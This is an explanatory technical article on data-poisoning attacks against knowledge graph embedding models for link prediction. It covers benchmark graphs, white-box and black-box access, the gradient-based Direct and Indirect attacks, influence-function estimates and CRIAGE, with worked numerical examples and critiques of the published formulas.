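# White-box adversarial attacks on knowledge graph embeddings, and how they compare with black-box attacks

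## Link prediction, data poisoning and what the attacker can see

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Ferdinand Maria, father of, Violante). Search engines, social networks and online shops rely on these graphs, which are nearly always incomplete. A knowledge graph embedding (KGE) model uses machine learning to predict the missing facts. It represents each entity and each relation as a vector of numbers, called an embedding, and uses a triple's three vectors to compute how plausible the triple is. An adversarial attack on a KGE model is a small, deliberate change to the graph that makes the model's predictions worse. A white-box attacker uses the model's internals to choose the change, while a black-box attacker has to choose it without them.

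Research on such attacks is recent. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) presented *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding* as the first study of the subject. In *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, an October 2025 survey whose search for papers ended a year earlier, Sharma, Kouagou and Ngonga Ngomo still judged the work to be at an early stage. They also distinguish attacks from ordinary noise, which can look similar from outside. Noise is accidental and can fall anywhere in the graph, whereas an attacker picks the triples that will do the most harm.

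### From a missing triple to a rank

*Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications* (Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh, 2019) uses the Bavarian ruling family as an example. The graph contains the triple that makes Ferdinand Maria the father of Violante, but lacks the one that makes Princess Henriette her parent. Predicting that missing triple is a link prediction task. Suppose the graph also states that Ferdinand Maria and Henriette were married. A human reader would infer the answer from these facts, whereas a KGE model relies on the positions of its vectors, which training has adjusted until the recorded triples score well and, as a result, the missing triple does too. In the paper's example, deleting the father triple and retraining the model changes its answer about Henriette's child, even though no triple containing Henriette was changed.

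What "scores well" means depends on the scoring function f(s, r, o), which turns the three embeddings into one number. Four models recur throughout the attack literature. With s, r and o standing for the vectors and a subscript i for their i-th entries, the functions are:

| Model | Score f(s, r, o) | Family |
|---|---|---|
| TransE | −‖s + r − o‖ | additive |
| DistMult | Σ s_i r_i o_i | multiplicative |
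| ComplEx | Re(Σ s_i r_i ō_i), with complex entries | multiplicative |
| ConvE | ⟨g(s, r), o⟩, where g is a small convolutional network | multiplicative |

TransE represents entities and relations as vectors, and a triple is plausible if the subject vector plus the relation vector is close to the object vector. The score is the negative of the distance between them. For example, if Henriette has the toy vector (1, 2) and "parent of" has the vector (2, −1), their sum is (3, 1). If Violante is at (3, 1.5), the distance is 0.5 and her score is −0.5. If the city of Munich is at (0, 1), its score is −3, so Violante is the better answer.

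DistMult multiplies the three vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. On the same toy numbers, Violante scores 6 − 3 = 3 and Munich scores −2. But the order of multiplication doesn't matter, so DistMult also gives 3 to the false triple in which Violante is the parent of Henriette. ComplEx avoids this symmetry by using complex numbers. In its formula, ō is the complex conjugate of the object's vector, and Re keeps the real part of the sum. For one-entry vectors with s = 1, r = i and o = i, the score is Re(1 · i · (−i)) = 1, and swapping subject and object changes it to Re(i · i · 1) = −1.

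ConvE replaces the plain product of subject and relation with a network, g(s, r) = σ(vec(σ([r̄, s̄] ∗ Ω))W). The bar here means that a vector is folded into a two-dimensional grid. The model slides learned filters Ω over the two grids together, applies the sigmoid function σ, flattens the result, multiplies it by a weight matrix W and applies σ again. The score is the dot product of the output with o.

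Whether a model is additive or multiplicative affects which attacks can be used against it. For example, the method of Pezeshkpour and colleagues applies only to multiplicative models.

A graph contains only true triples, so training has to generate false ones. For each true triple t, it replaces the subject or the object with another entity and treats the corrupted triple t′ as false, though some of these will be true because the graph is incomplete. The loss for one true triple is L(t, θ) = ℓ(t, θ) + Σ ℓ(t′, θ), where θ is all the model's parameters and the sum runs over the corrupted versions of t. Training looks for the θ that minimizes the total loss over the graph. Pezeshkpour and colleagues use binary cross-entropy for ℓ, which pushes σ(f) towards 1 for triples in the graph and towards 0 for the rest. Every triple about Violante influences the same Violante vector, so editing one affects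 how the model scores the others, and every attack on these models relies on this effect.

Researchers test a trained model by how highly it ranks true triples held back from training. For the test triple (Henriette, parent of, Violante), the evaluator tries every entity in the graph as the object, scores each resulting triple with the model, sorts the scores and records Violante's rank. The evaluator then does the same for the subject. The ranking ignores other triples already known to be true. These form the filter set, which creates a separate problem when an attacker adds triples.

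Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) and Hits@1 both summarize the ranks. MRR is the average of 1/rank, and Hits@1 is the share of correct answers ranked first. For three test predictions with ranks 1, 2 and 10, MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 = 0.53 and Hits@1 is 1/3. If an attack pushes the first answer from rank 1 to 2, MRR falls to 0.37 and Hits@1 to zero. If it instead pushes the third answer from 10 to 100, MRR falls only to 0.50. An attacker who wants a large drop in MRR should therefore target predictions where the model ranks the correct answer first.

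### Two benchmark graphs

Most published comparisons use WN18RR and FB15k-237. WN18RR comes from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and has relations such as "has part" and "derivationally related form". FB15k-237 comes from Freebase, a general encyclopaedic graph. The first attack papers used the older WN18 and FB15k, so their figures cannot be compared directly with later ones.

| | WN18RR | FB15k-237 |
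|---|---|---|
| Entities | 40,943 | 14,541 |
| Relations | 11 | 237 |
| Training triples | 86,835 | 272,115 |
| Validation and test triples | 6,168 | 38,001 |
| Entity occurrences per entity | 4.54 | 42.65 |
| Triples per relation | 8,455 | 1,309 |

The figures come from *Mind The Margins* (Memariani, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which defines entity density as twice the number of triples divided by the number of entities, since each triple mentions two entities. They include the training, validation and test splits. On the training triples alone, the averages are about 4.2 for WN18RR and 37 for FB15k-237. Deleting one training triple thus removes roughly a quarter of what the model can learn about an average entity in WN18RR, but less than 3 per cent in FB15k-237. WN18RR is sparse only in its number of triples per entity, as it has a great many triples per relation.

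*When Confidence Turns Against You* (Memariani, Sharma and colleagues) gives different figures, listing 22 relations and a density of 2.27 for WN18RR, and a density of 21.33 for FB15k-237. Both densities are exactly half of what the formula printed beside them yields. The 22 probably counts each relation's inverse as a separate relation, and the triples-per-relation figure in the same table is correct only with 11. *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021) gives smaller entity counts, 40,559 for WN18RR and 14,505 for FB15k-237, because it excludes validation and test triples whose entities never occur in training.

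Even without an attack, the models were far from perfect on either graph. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured an MRR between 0.32 and 0.34 for all four models on FB15k-237. On WN18RR, the MRR was 0.51 for ComplEx, 0.48 for DistMult, 0.44 for ConvE and 0.21 for TransE, which had a Hits@1 of 0.02.

### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Security researchers distinguish evasion attacks, which alter the inputs to a trained model, from poisoning attacks, which alter the data before training. The attacks on KGE models discussed here are poisoning attacks. A link-prediction query contains only an entity and a relation, so an attacker can change little unnoticed at test time, whereas many people may be able to edit the training graph.

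Let G be the training graph, z the target triple and M the budget, meaning the number of edits the attacker can afford. The attacker wants a set of edits that turns G into G′ and

minimises f(z; θ′) over all G′ within M edits of G,

where θ′ is the θ that minimises the sum of L(t, θ) over all t in G′.

The second line is the model owner's ordinary training run, nested inside the first. The problem therefore has two levels: the attacker optimises over graphs, and the value of each graph depends on the outcome of another optimisation. Even with complete knowledge of the model, the attacker can influence θ′ only by editing the data. Zhang and colleagues state the problem in this form, along with the reverse problem, in which the attacker promotes a false triple instead of demoting a true one.

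An attacker could find the most damaging edit by trying every one and retraining the model each time, but on large graphs this takes too long. Pezeshkpour and colleagues did something close to this to check their approximations. On two small graphs, with 14 and 104 entities, they removed the neighbours of a random target triple one at a time and retrained the model after each removal. On larger graphs, each retraining takes longer, with time growing at least in proportion to the size of the graph, and there are more edits to try. Additions are especially numerous because a new triple that keeps one entity of the target can combine it with any relation and any other entity. FB15k-237 allows 14,541 × 237, or about 3.4 million, such triples. At one minute per retraining, trying them all would take six and a half years for just one of the target's two entities. YAGO3-10, which has 123,170 entities,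 allows some 4.5 million.

There are far fewer possible deletions than additions, since only existing triples can be deleted. *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021) puts the maximum number of candidate deletions on FB15k-237 in the thousands per target. Retraining a model thousands of times for each of a hundred targets is still out of reach for most laboratories. An attacker who can make more than one edit must also consider combinations of edits. Altering 2 per cent of WN18RR's 86,835 training triples means choosing 1,737 of them, and the number of possible choices has more than 3,000 digits.

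Attacks on image classifiers avoid such a search by following a gradient. The attacker can compute how the model's output responds when a pixel becomes very slightly brighter, and many tiny changes add up to a successful attack. A triple is either in the graph or not, so it can't be changed slightly, and replacing Violante with Munich produces a different statement. *Mind The Margins*, by Memariani and colleagues, adds that an image attack has to flip one label, while an attack on link prediction has to move one score relative to the scores of thousands of competitors.

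Attacks on ordinary graphs, which have one kind of edge, treat edges as if they were continuous. They represent the graph as a table with a number for every pair of nodes and take gradients with respect to those numbers. A knowledge graph needs a number for every combination of subject, relation and object. For FB15k-237 that is 14,541 × 237 × 14,541, or about 50 billion entries, nearly all of them zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues give this as the reason the older attacks do not carry over to knowledge graphs.

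Every practical attack narrows the candidate edits, usually to the neighbourhood of the target (the training triples that share an entity with it), and estimates the damage an edit would do instead of retraining the model to measure it. White-box and black-box attacks address the same two-level problem but use different information to make the estimate.

### What the attacker can see

An attacker with full access to the model's parameters, scoring function and loss can compute gradients. Zhang and colleagues use the derivative of the target triple's score with respect to an entity's embedding. Bhardwaj and colleagues compare the gradient of the loss at the target triple with the gradient at each neighbouring triple. They assume that triples whose gradients move the parameters in the same direction support one another.

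An attacker with less access can work from the embeddings alone. For DistMult, the attacker can multiply a triple's three vectors entry by entry, leaving out the final sum, to get a vector that describes the triple, and then look for neighbouring triples with similar vectors. This requires neither gradients nor knowledge of the loss. In TransE, DistMult and ComplEx, the embeddings are the only parameters, so an attacker who has them needs only the training recipe to compute gradients as well. For ConvE, the attacker would also need the model's filters and weight matrix.

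An attacker can also use a record of the model's training. Gradient Rollback, which Lawrence, Sztyler and Niepert devised in 2021 to explain predictions, stores the parameter updates caused by each training triple. Bhardwaj and colleagues turned it into a deletion attack for comparison. The attacker must have been present during training or have the logs, and a benchmark graph requires storing millions of updates.

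Score access is much weaker. The attacker submits a triple and gets back a plausibility score, as a customer of a prediction service might, without seeing inside the model. *When Confidence Turns Against You*, by Memariani and colleagues, uses this setting. Their method relies only on the order of the scores, so it would still work if a service compressed its raw scores into a range from 0 to 1.

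The attacker with the least access sees the training graph and any accompanying text, such as entity names, but gets no response from the model. This attacker can still use the graph to train a surrogate, a private model that stands in for the victim, and compute scores, embeddings and gradients from it, but cannot see those of the victim itself.

Papers differ on where white-box ends and black-box begins. Bhardwaj and colleagues define white-box as knowledge of the architecture plus access to the learned embeddings, which fits their similarity attacks well but omits the record that Gradient Rollback needs. In *When Confidence Turns Against You*, Memariani and colleagues require parameters, scoring function and gradients for a white-box attack, and reserve "black-box" for an attacker who has only the training graph. Their own score-based attack falls between the two. Yet the same paper lists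 as black-box a method by Banerjee and colleagues in which a learning agent picks triples by observing how the target's score responds, information that the training graph alone does not provide.

In image research, "black-box" usually has the wider meaning, in which the attacker cannot see parameters or gradients but can query the model. Memariani and colleagues, in *Mind The Margins*, report a further split between attacks that see only the predicted label and attacks that see a confidence score. Bhardwaj and colleagues use the term differently when they describe influence functions as a technique for explaining "black-box models", meaning models that are hard to interpret. The technique itself needs full gradients.

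These differences affect what a strong black-box result shows. If black-box access includes queries, the result may depend on information leaked from the victim, whereas without queries it shows what an attacker can learn from the public data alone. The narrower sense, which excludes queries, is more informative for a comparison with white-box attacks. Below, "black-box" therefore means that the attacker has the training graph and text but nothing from the victim, except where score access is stated.

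### One prediction or the whole test set

An attack can be targeted or non-targeted, whatever access the attacker has. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to push particular triples down the ranking. For example, a fraudster might want the system to stop linking one person to one criminal. In a non-targeted attack, the attacker tries to lower performance over the whole test set by maximising the drop in MRR from the clean model to the model trained on the edited graph.

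MRR scores from targeted attacks are not directly comparable with scores on a full test set. In the targeted experiments of Bhardwaj and colleagues, the targets are test triples that the victim model already ranked first, up to 100 for each combination of model and graph. Their MRR before the attack is therefore 1.00 by construction, while the same models score between 0.21 and 0.51 on the full test sets. The attacker gets one edit per target, so it makes at most 100 edits, or about 0.1 per cent of WN18RR's training triples, all next to the target triples. TransE ranked only 15 WN18RR test triples first, against 1,109 for DistMult, so percentages for TransE on that graph are based on very few targets.

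Non-targeted studies allow more edits but use a harder measure of success. In *When Confidence Turns Against You*, Memariani and colleagues alter 2, 4 or 6 per cent of the training triples and measure the drop in performance over every test triple, without aiming any edit at a particular one. A relative loss of 10 per cent under these conditions is not equivalent to a loss of 10 per cent on 100 hand-picked targets, and neither figure can be converted into the other.

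## Attacks that shift an entity's embedding along the gradient

The Direct attack of Zhang and colleagues avoids retraining by considering only the embedding of the target triple's subject. The attacker works out which way this embedding would have to move to make the triple less plausible, then looks for edits to the training graph that should push it that way. Zhang and colleagues shift an entity's embedding rather than a relation's because a relation usually appears in far more triples, so one edit hardly changes its embedding.

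### From a gradient to a ranking of edits

Let (s, r, o) be the target triple. The attacker differentiates its score with respect to s while holding the other embeddings fixed. The gradient points in the direction in which the score rises fastest, so the attacker takes a small step the opposite way:

δ = −ε · ∂f(s, r, o)/∂s

Here ε is the step size, and s + δ is where the attacker would like the subject to end up after retraining.

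For a deletion, the candidates are existing triples (s, r′, o′). The attacker scores each candidate twice, once with s where it is and once with s shifted, and computes the benefit of deleting it:

η⁻ = f(s, r′, o′) − λ₁ f(s + δ, r′, o′)

The weight λ₁ sets how much the second score counts. Zhang and colleagues justify the first term by noting that training raises the scores of the triples in the graph, so a highly plausible triple has probably had a large influence on the position of s. The second term makes the attacker less likely to delete triples that would still score well after the shift, because these triples help pull s towards the new position.

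For an addition, the signs are reversed and each term has its own weight:

η⁺ = λ₂ f(s + δ, r′, o′) − λ₃ f(s, r′, o′)

A good triple to add is one that the model scores low now but would score higher with s in the new position. Training then adjusts the embeddings to raise the triple's score, which moves s in the direction the attacker wants. In either case, the attacker ranks the candidates once and makes the M edits with the highest benefit.

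A two-dimensional DistMult model shows the arithmetic. The gradient of DistMult's score with respect to s is r∘o, the entry-by-entry product of the other two vectors. Suppose that r∘o = (1, 0.5) for the target, that ε = 0.5 and that s = (1, 3). The shift is then δ = (−0.5, −0.25), which moves s to (0.5, 2.75) and lowers the target's score from 2.5 to 1.875. Two training triples with the same subject are candidates for deletion:

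| Candidate's r′∘o′ | Score before shift | Score after shift | η⁻ with λ₁ = 1 | η⁻ with λ₁ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| (0, 2) | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

With λ₁ = 1, the benefit is the fall in the candidate's score. The first candidate's score falls by 1.0 and the second's by 0.5, so the attacker deletes the first. The starting position of s doesn't affect this choice. With λ₁ = 0.8, the starting position does matter, and the attacker deletes the second candidate because its score was high to begin with.

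The equal-weight case has a simple form. Substituting δ into the deletion formula gives

η⁻ = f(s, r′, o′) − f(s + δ, r′, o′) = ε (r∘o) · (r′∘o′)

The first and second brackets are the gradients of the target's and the candidate's scores, respectively, with respect to s, so the attack ranks deletions by the dot product of these gradients. For the candidates above, the products are 2 and 1, and multiplying by ε gives 1.0 and 0.5 again. Additions get the same product with a minus sign, so a new triple with r′∘o′ = (−2, 0) would have a benefit of 1.0.

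This equality is exact for any model whose score is linear in s, including ComplEx. For TransE it is an approximation that improves with smaller steps. For other values of λ₁, the DistMult formula becomes (1 − λ₁) f(s, r′, o′) + λ₁ ε (r∘o) · (r′∘o′), which combines the candidate's current plausibility with the agreement between the gradients. The choice of weight can therefore decide which triple the attacker deletes, but Zhang and colleagues report neither their weights nor their step size. The gradient-similarity attacks of Bhardwaj and colleagues also compare gradients, but they take the gradients of the loss instead of the score, over all the model's parameters.

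A dot product also depends on the vectors' lengths. In DistMult, doubling a candidate's r′∘o′ doubles its benefit without changing its direction. In TransE with ordinary Euclidean distance, every gradient with respect to s has length 1, so only the angle between the two gradients matters. This may partly explain why Bhardwaj and colleagues later found the attack more effective on TransE than on multiplicative models. They suggested instead that a benefit computed as a difference suits additive models better, but they tested neither explanation.

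### Passing the shift along a path

Every direct edit touches an entity in the target triple, so a data owner could find it by inspecting the triples around that entity. Zhang and colleagues designed the Indirect attack to be harder to spot. The attacker edits triples around a proxy, an entity K steps away from s in the graph, and relies on training to carry the effect back to s. The number of triples a defender has to inspect grows exponentially with K, and a defender who finds a suspicious triple cannot tell which prediction it was meant to spoil. Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes the attack harder to detect, but they did not run a detection method against either attack.

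The attacker begins with the desired shift δ of the subject and works outwards. Suppose that s is linked to a neighbour e₁ by the relation r₁. The attacker looks for the shift φ of the neighbour, with length ε, that maximises

f(s + δ, r₁, e₁ + φ) − f(s, r₁, e₁ + φ)

The attacker should shift the neighbour to where the triple linking it to s scores higher with the shifted subject than with the original one. In DistMult, the part of this score difference that depends on φ is (δ∘r₁) · φ, so the best φ points along δ∘r₁. With δ = (−0.5, −0.25) as before and r₁ = (1, 2), δ∘r₁ is (−0.5, −0.5), and a step of length 0.5 in that direction is about (−0.35, −0.35). If e₁ is the proxy, the attacker ranks edits to its triples with the same benefit formulas, using φ in place of δ. On a longer path, the attacker repeats the calculation from e₁ to e₂, and then from each entity to the next, until reaching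 the proxy.

The effect weakens on the way back. An entity with hundreds of triples barely moves when one of its neighbours does, because all the others hold it in place. Zhang and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for paths that run through well-connected entities:

ψ = η − λ log( (1/K) Σ n_{k−1} + max n_{k−1} )

Here η is the benefit of the edit at the proxy, n_k is the number of training triples that contain the k-th entity on the path, and n₀ is the count for s. The sum and the maximum run from k = 1 to K − 1. The formula includes the maximum because a single highly connected entity can block a path even when the path's average is acceptable. In practice, the attacker first uses the penalty to pick the best few paths and then chooses edits at their proxies.

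Zhang and colleagues tested only K = 1, where the proxy is an immediate neighbour of s. At that value, the sum and the maximum have no terms, so the penalty as printed is undefined. The factor 1/K suggests that both were meant to run to K, but then the penalty at K = 1 depends only on the number of triples containing s, which is the same for every path from s. Either way, the formula could not have distinguished good paths from bad ones in the published experiments. The experiments also did not test whether an attacker can pass a shift along a longer path.

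### The original experiments

Zhang and colleagues attacked TransE, TransR and RESCAL, all with 50-dimensional embeddings. TransR is a variant of TransE that first projects entities into a space specific to the relation. RESCAL is a multiplicative model with a full matrix for each relation, which DistMult simplifies to a vector. They drew 100 random test triples as targets from each of FB15k and WN18 and made all the edits for these targets to the graph at once. The targets were not limited to triples that the model ranked first, so their MRR before the attack was between 0.19 and 0.44.

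The table gives the MRR on the targets after each attack and, in brackets, after the same number of random edits of the same kind.

| Graph and attack | Edits per target | TransE | TransR | RESCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k, no attack | 0 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Direct deletion | 4 | 0.19 (0.26) | 0.18 (0.25) | 0.13 (0.19) |
| Direct addition | 8 | 0.24 (0.24) | 0.21 (0.23) | 0.17 (0.20) |
| Indirect deletion | 20 | 0.22 (0.27) | 0.21 (0.25) | 0.16 (0.20) |
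| Indirect addition | 60 | 0.23 (0.25) | 0.22 (0.25) | 0.17 (0.19) |
| WN18, no attack | 0 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Direct deletion | 1 | 0.11 (0.36) | 0.11 (0.43) | 0.02 (0.40) |
| Direct addition | 6 | 0.21 (0.30) | 0.22 (0.41) | 0.30 (0.44) |
| Indirect deletion | 5 | 0.35 (0.44) | 0.41 (0.45) | 0.38 (0.42) |
| Indirect addition | 20 | 0.32 (0.42) | 0.34 (0.40) | 0.39 (0.41) |

Direct deletion on WN18 was by far the strongest attack. Deleting one triple per target reduced the MRR of TransE and TransR by about three quarters and that of RESCAL by 95 per cent, while deleting a random triple next to the target reduced MRR by at most 8 per cent. RESCAL ranked 72 per cent of the correct answers in its top ten before the attack and 5 per cent afterwards. On FB15k, four deletions per target reduced MRR by only a quarter to a third. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to FB15k having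 many more facts per entity.

Additions did less damage than deletions despite their larger budgets, and against TransE on FB15k the chosen additions lowered the MRR no further than random ones. When Zhang and colleagues varied the budget for TransE on WN18, up to eight additions or four deletions, the MRR fell quickly at first and then levelled off. They attribute this to the attacker making the most valuable edits first.

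The evidence for the Indirect attack is weaker. Most of its effects on MRR are between 0.02 and 0.05, and random edits alone changed MRR by as much. For example, random indirect deletions raised TransE's MRR on WN18 from 0.39 to 0.44. The paper reports a single figure for each setting and no measure of variation between training runs. Still, the Indirect attack left the MRR below both the clean and the random figure in all twelve comparisons, which would be unlikely if it had no effect. It needed three to eight times as many edits as the Direct attack, and an attack that adds as many as 6,000 triples for 100 targets is hardly stealthy.

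Both attacks take little computation. On a laptop with 4 GB of memory, choosing the edits for one target took 0.13 seconds for direct deletion and 3.36 seconds for direct addition. Indirect deletion took 1.22 seconds and indirect addition 14.04. The addition times depend on the sample size, because the attacker scores only a random subset of the millions of possible new triples. Zhang and colleagues do not state the size of that subset. Bhardwaj and colleagues, who wrote their own implementation because none was public, tried 5 per cent and 20 per cent of the candidates. The larger sample made almost no difference except for TransE on WN18RR, where there were only 15 targets.

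### Which triples count as candidates

The original paper is inconsistent about which triples the attacker may delete. Zhang and colleagues first describe them as facts that "directly involve" the entity, which would include triples with s as either subject or object. Their formal definition allows only triples with s as the subject. Added triples must also have s as the subject, but they can use any relation and any object.

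This rule excludes many possible deletions. An attacker who follows the definition could not delete (Ferdinand Maria, father of, Violante) to spoil the prediction (Henriette, parent of, Violante), because Henriette does not appear in the father triple. Zhang and colleagues present shifting the subject as one case of a method that works for either entity, and an attacker who shifted Violante instead could delete that triple. If the graph also contains the inverse of the target, (Violante, child of, Henriette), the definition excludes it because Henriette is the object. A mirror-image definition, which would admit only triples with Violante as the object, would exclude it too. The Indirect attack cannot delete it either, because that attack avoids facts that contain the target's own entities.

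Later papers differ on which triples the attack considers as candidates. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe the original attack as limited to the subject's neighbourhood and, for a fair comparison, extend it to the neighbourhood of both entities, which includes the inverse. They do not explain how they score a triple that contains o but not s. Shifting s leaves that triple's score unchanged, so the attacker needs a second gradient, taken with respect to o, and a way to compare the two sets of benefits. *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues, 2025) keeps the narrower rule, describing the Direct attack as considering only triples whose subject is the target's subject. Results published under the same name can therefore come from different sets of candidates.

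The narrow rule might make the Direct attack look weaker than its formula is. If a model predicts a triple mainly because it has seen the inverse, an attacker who cannot delete the inverse may achieve little by deleting other triples. This is untested, since none of these papers runs the attack with and without the inverse among the candidates. Lonardi and colleagues offer only indirect evidence. They compared the Direct attack with Kelpie, an explanation method whose candidates include triples with s as the object, on 50 ComplEx predictions from FB15k-237. With one deletion each, the two methods left almost the same MRR, 0.89 and 0.88. But the methods also rank their candidates differently, and the paper does not report how many of the 50 predictions had an inverse in the training graph.

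Widening the candidate set might not be enough. Suppose that, in the DistMult example, the model has learned nearly the same vector for a relation and its inverse. The inverse triple's gradient with respect to s is then about (1, 0.5), the same as the target's. With equal weights, the benefit of deleting the inverse triple is 0.5 × 1.25 = 0.625, which is less than the 1.0 for the candidate with r′∘o′ = (2, 0). The attacker would still delete that candidate because its vector is longer, even though the inverse triple's vector is closer in direction to the target's.

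## Attacks that estimate the effect of retraining

The Direct attack checks whether a candidate triple and the target pull an embedding in the same direction, but not how strongly the other triples constrain that embedding. If Henriette appears in a hundred triples, deleting one of them will probably move her vector much less than if she appears in three. To account for this, the attacker has to estimate what the embeddings would be if the owner retrained the model without the candidate. Statisticians have long used influence functions for such estimates, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning.

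### The influence-function estimate

Let J(θ) be the total loss over the training graph and θ̂ the parameters that minimise it. Instead of deleting a triple t outright, suppose the attacker lowers its weight in the total from 1 to 1 − w. Training then minimises J(θ) − w L(t, θ), and at the new minimum θ_w the gradient is zero:

∇J(θ_w) − w ∇L(t, θ_w) = 0

Differentiating this equation with respect to w at w = 0 gives

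H · dθ_w/dw = ∇L(t, θ̂)

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J at θ̂. It describes how sharply the total loss curves upwards as the parameters move away from the minimum. Multiplying both sides by H⁻¹ gives the rate at which the parameters move as the triple loses weight. A deletion takes w all the way to 1, and the estimate assumes that the rate stays the same throughout. With θ′ for the retrained parameters,

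θ′ − θ̂ ≈ H⁻¹ ∇L(t, θ̂)

The chain rule turns this into the change in the score of the target triple z:

f(z; θ′) − f(z; θ̂) ≈ ∇f(z; θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(t, θ̂)

Koh and Liang estimate the change in the loss at a test point instead of the change in a score, but the derivation is the same. The attacker evaluates the formula for every candidate triple and deletes the one with the most negative result.

The rightmost factor, ∇L(t, θ̂), is the direction in which the parameters move when t is removed from training. H⁻¹ shrinks this movement in directions that would sharply raise the loss on other triples and enlarges it in directions that wouldn't. Multiplying by the gradient ∇f(z; θ̂) then estimates how much the movement raises or lowers the target's score.

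The Hessian can change which triple the attacker deletes. In the DistMult example above, two candidates had dot products of 2 and 1 with the target's gradient, so the equal-weight Direct attack deleted the first. Suppose the model fits both candidates equally well, and the total loss has a curvature of 4 along the first entry of s and 1 along the second. Dividing each product by the matching curvature gives 0.5 and 1. The attacker now deletes the second candidate, because the other triples constrain the second entry of s less.

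Koh and Liang trained a classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left the Hessian out of their estimate, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a 7, but many of those images were actually harmful.

### Assumptions and cost

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, where the gradient is zero. Model owners often stop training earlier, for example when performance on the validation triples no longer improves.

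H must also be invertible, which is not guaranteed for a KGE model. In TransE, adding the same vector to every entity leaves every s + r − o unchanged. The total loss is therefore flat in that direction, and H⁻¹ does not exist unless training includes a penalty or a length limit that removes the flatness. If training stops short of a minimum, the loss can also curve downward in some directions. Koh and Liang deal with this by replacing the loss with a convex quadratic approximation around the parameters that training reached.

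Finally, the change has to be small for the estimate to be accurate. For example, a model with one parameter, θ, can be fitted to the numbers 1, 2 and 6 by minimising (θ − 1)² + (θ − 2)² + (θ − 6)². The minimum is at the mean, 3. Removing the 6 lowers the mean to 1.5. The new mean can also be estimated without refitting. Each squared term has a second derivative of 2, so H = 6, and the gradient of the removed term at θ = 3 is 2(3 − 6) = −6. The estimated change is −6/6 = −1, which gives a new mean of 2.0 instead of the correct 1.5.

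The estimate falls short because H still includes the curvature of the removed term. The two remaining terms have a total curvature of 4, so the corrected shift is −6/4 = −1.5, which gives the exact answer of 1.5. The correction is exact here because the loss is quadratic and its curvature is the same everywhere. In a KGE model, the curvature changes as the vectors move, so the corrected estimate is approximate.

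For a mean of n numbers, the uncorrected estimate captures (n − 1)/n of the true change. If embeddings behaved the same way, it would capture about 75 per cent of the change for an entity with four training triples, the average in WN18RR, and 97 per cent for one with 37, the average in FB15k-237. The comparison is rough because corrupted triples also constrain an entity's embedding. An attacker only needs to rank the candidates correctly, so the error matters only if its proportion differs between them. The target's subject and object can have very different numbers of triples, which makes the proportions differ.

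Time and memory are a more obvious obstacle. With n training examples and p parameters, building and inverting H takes on the order of np² + p³ operations. A 100-dimensional DistMult model of FB15k-237 has about 1.5 million parameters, so H has 2.2 trillion entries and fills almost 9 terabytes at four bytes each. Koh and Liang avoid building H. They approximate H⁻¹∇f(z) by repeatedly multiplying H by a vector, and each multiplication takes about as long as computing a gradient. The attacker does this once per target and then needs only one dot product per candidate. A faster version samples a single training example at each step. On a set of 55,000 images, 50,000 such steps gave accurate results.

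Koh and Liang checked their estimates by removing training images one at a time and retraining. For a logistic regression model, predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely across the 500 most influential images. They also checked 100 images on a convolutional network, but continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps instead of retraining from scratch. Retraining from scratch could have led to a different minimum, which the formula cannot predict.

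### CRIAGE: moving only the object

Pezeshkpour and colleagues reduced the computation with a method called CRIAGE (Completion Robustness and Interpretability via Adversarial Graph Edits), which allows only edits that share the target's object. To attack (Henriette, parent of, Violante), the attacker may delete or add triples of the form (s′, r′, Violante). CRIAGE assumes that these edits change only Violante's vector, so the Hessian H_o covers only that vector. For 100-dimensional embeddings, it has 10,000 entries instead of 2.2 trillion.

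Multiplicative models have a score of the form u · o, where u combines the subject and the relation. In DistMult, u is s∘r, and in ConvE it is the network output g(s, r). Let v be the same combination for the candidate, and let φ = σ(v · o) be the probability that the model gives the candidate. Adding the candidate to the graph adds −log φ to the loss. With respect to o, this term has the gradient −(1 − φ)v and the curvature φ(1 − φ)vvᵀ. Setting the gradient of the new total loss to zero, to first order, gives the shift of the object and the change in the target's score:

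Δo ≈ (1 − φ) (H_o + φ(1 − φ)vvᵀ)⁻¹ v

change in score ≈ u · Δo

The second bracket is the corrected Hessian of the one-parameter example, with the curvature of the new triple added to the old total.

For a deletion, Pezeshkpour and colleagues reverse the sign of the whole expression but keep the plus sign inside the bracket. This appears to be a mistake, since a deletion removes curvature. In the one-parameter example, the same formula would divide by 8 instead of 4 and predict a mean of 2.25, which is worse than using no correction. The wrong sign matters little when o has many triples. When o has few, the formula underestimates the effect of deleting the triples that contribute most of the curvature, which are the ones whose deletion would move o furthest.

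An attacker can apply the deletion formula to every training triple that shares the target's object. There are too many possible additions to test each one, so CRIAGE first uses gradients to find the vector v with the largest estimated effect, without requiring v to match a real subject and relation. A decoder network then translates v into a subject and a relation. Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained the decoder to recover known pairs from their vectors. It recovered both members of a pair in 90 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the model and graph. But they tested it on vectors from real pairs, and the best v for an attack may be far from the vector of any real pair. They did not measure how much the estimated damage falls when v is decoded.

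Many of the resulting triples are absurd. CRIAGE proposed adding that Al Jazira Club plays for Violante to attack the prediction that Violante is Henriette's child. It proposed adding that the United States has won the prize India to attack the prediction that Jalna District is in India. Pezeshkpour and colleagues observe that the additions are mostly attempts to change the object's apparent type. Checking which entity types each relation allows might therefore catch many of them.

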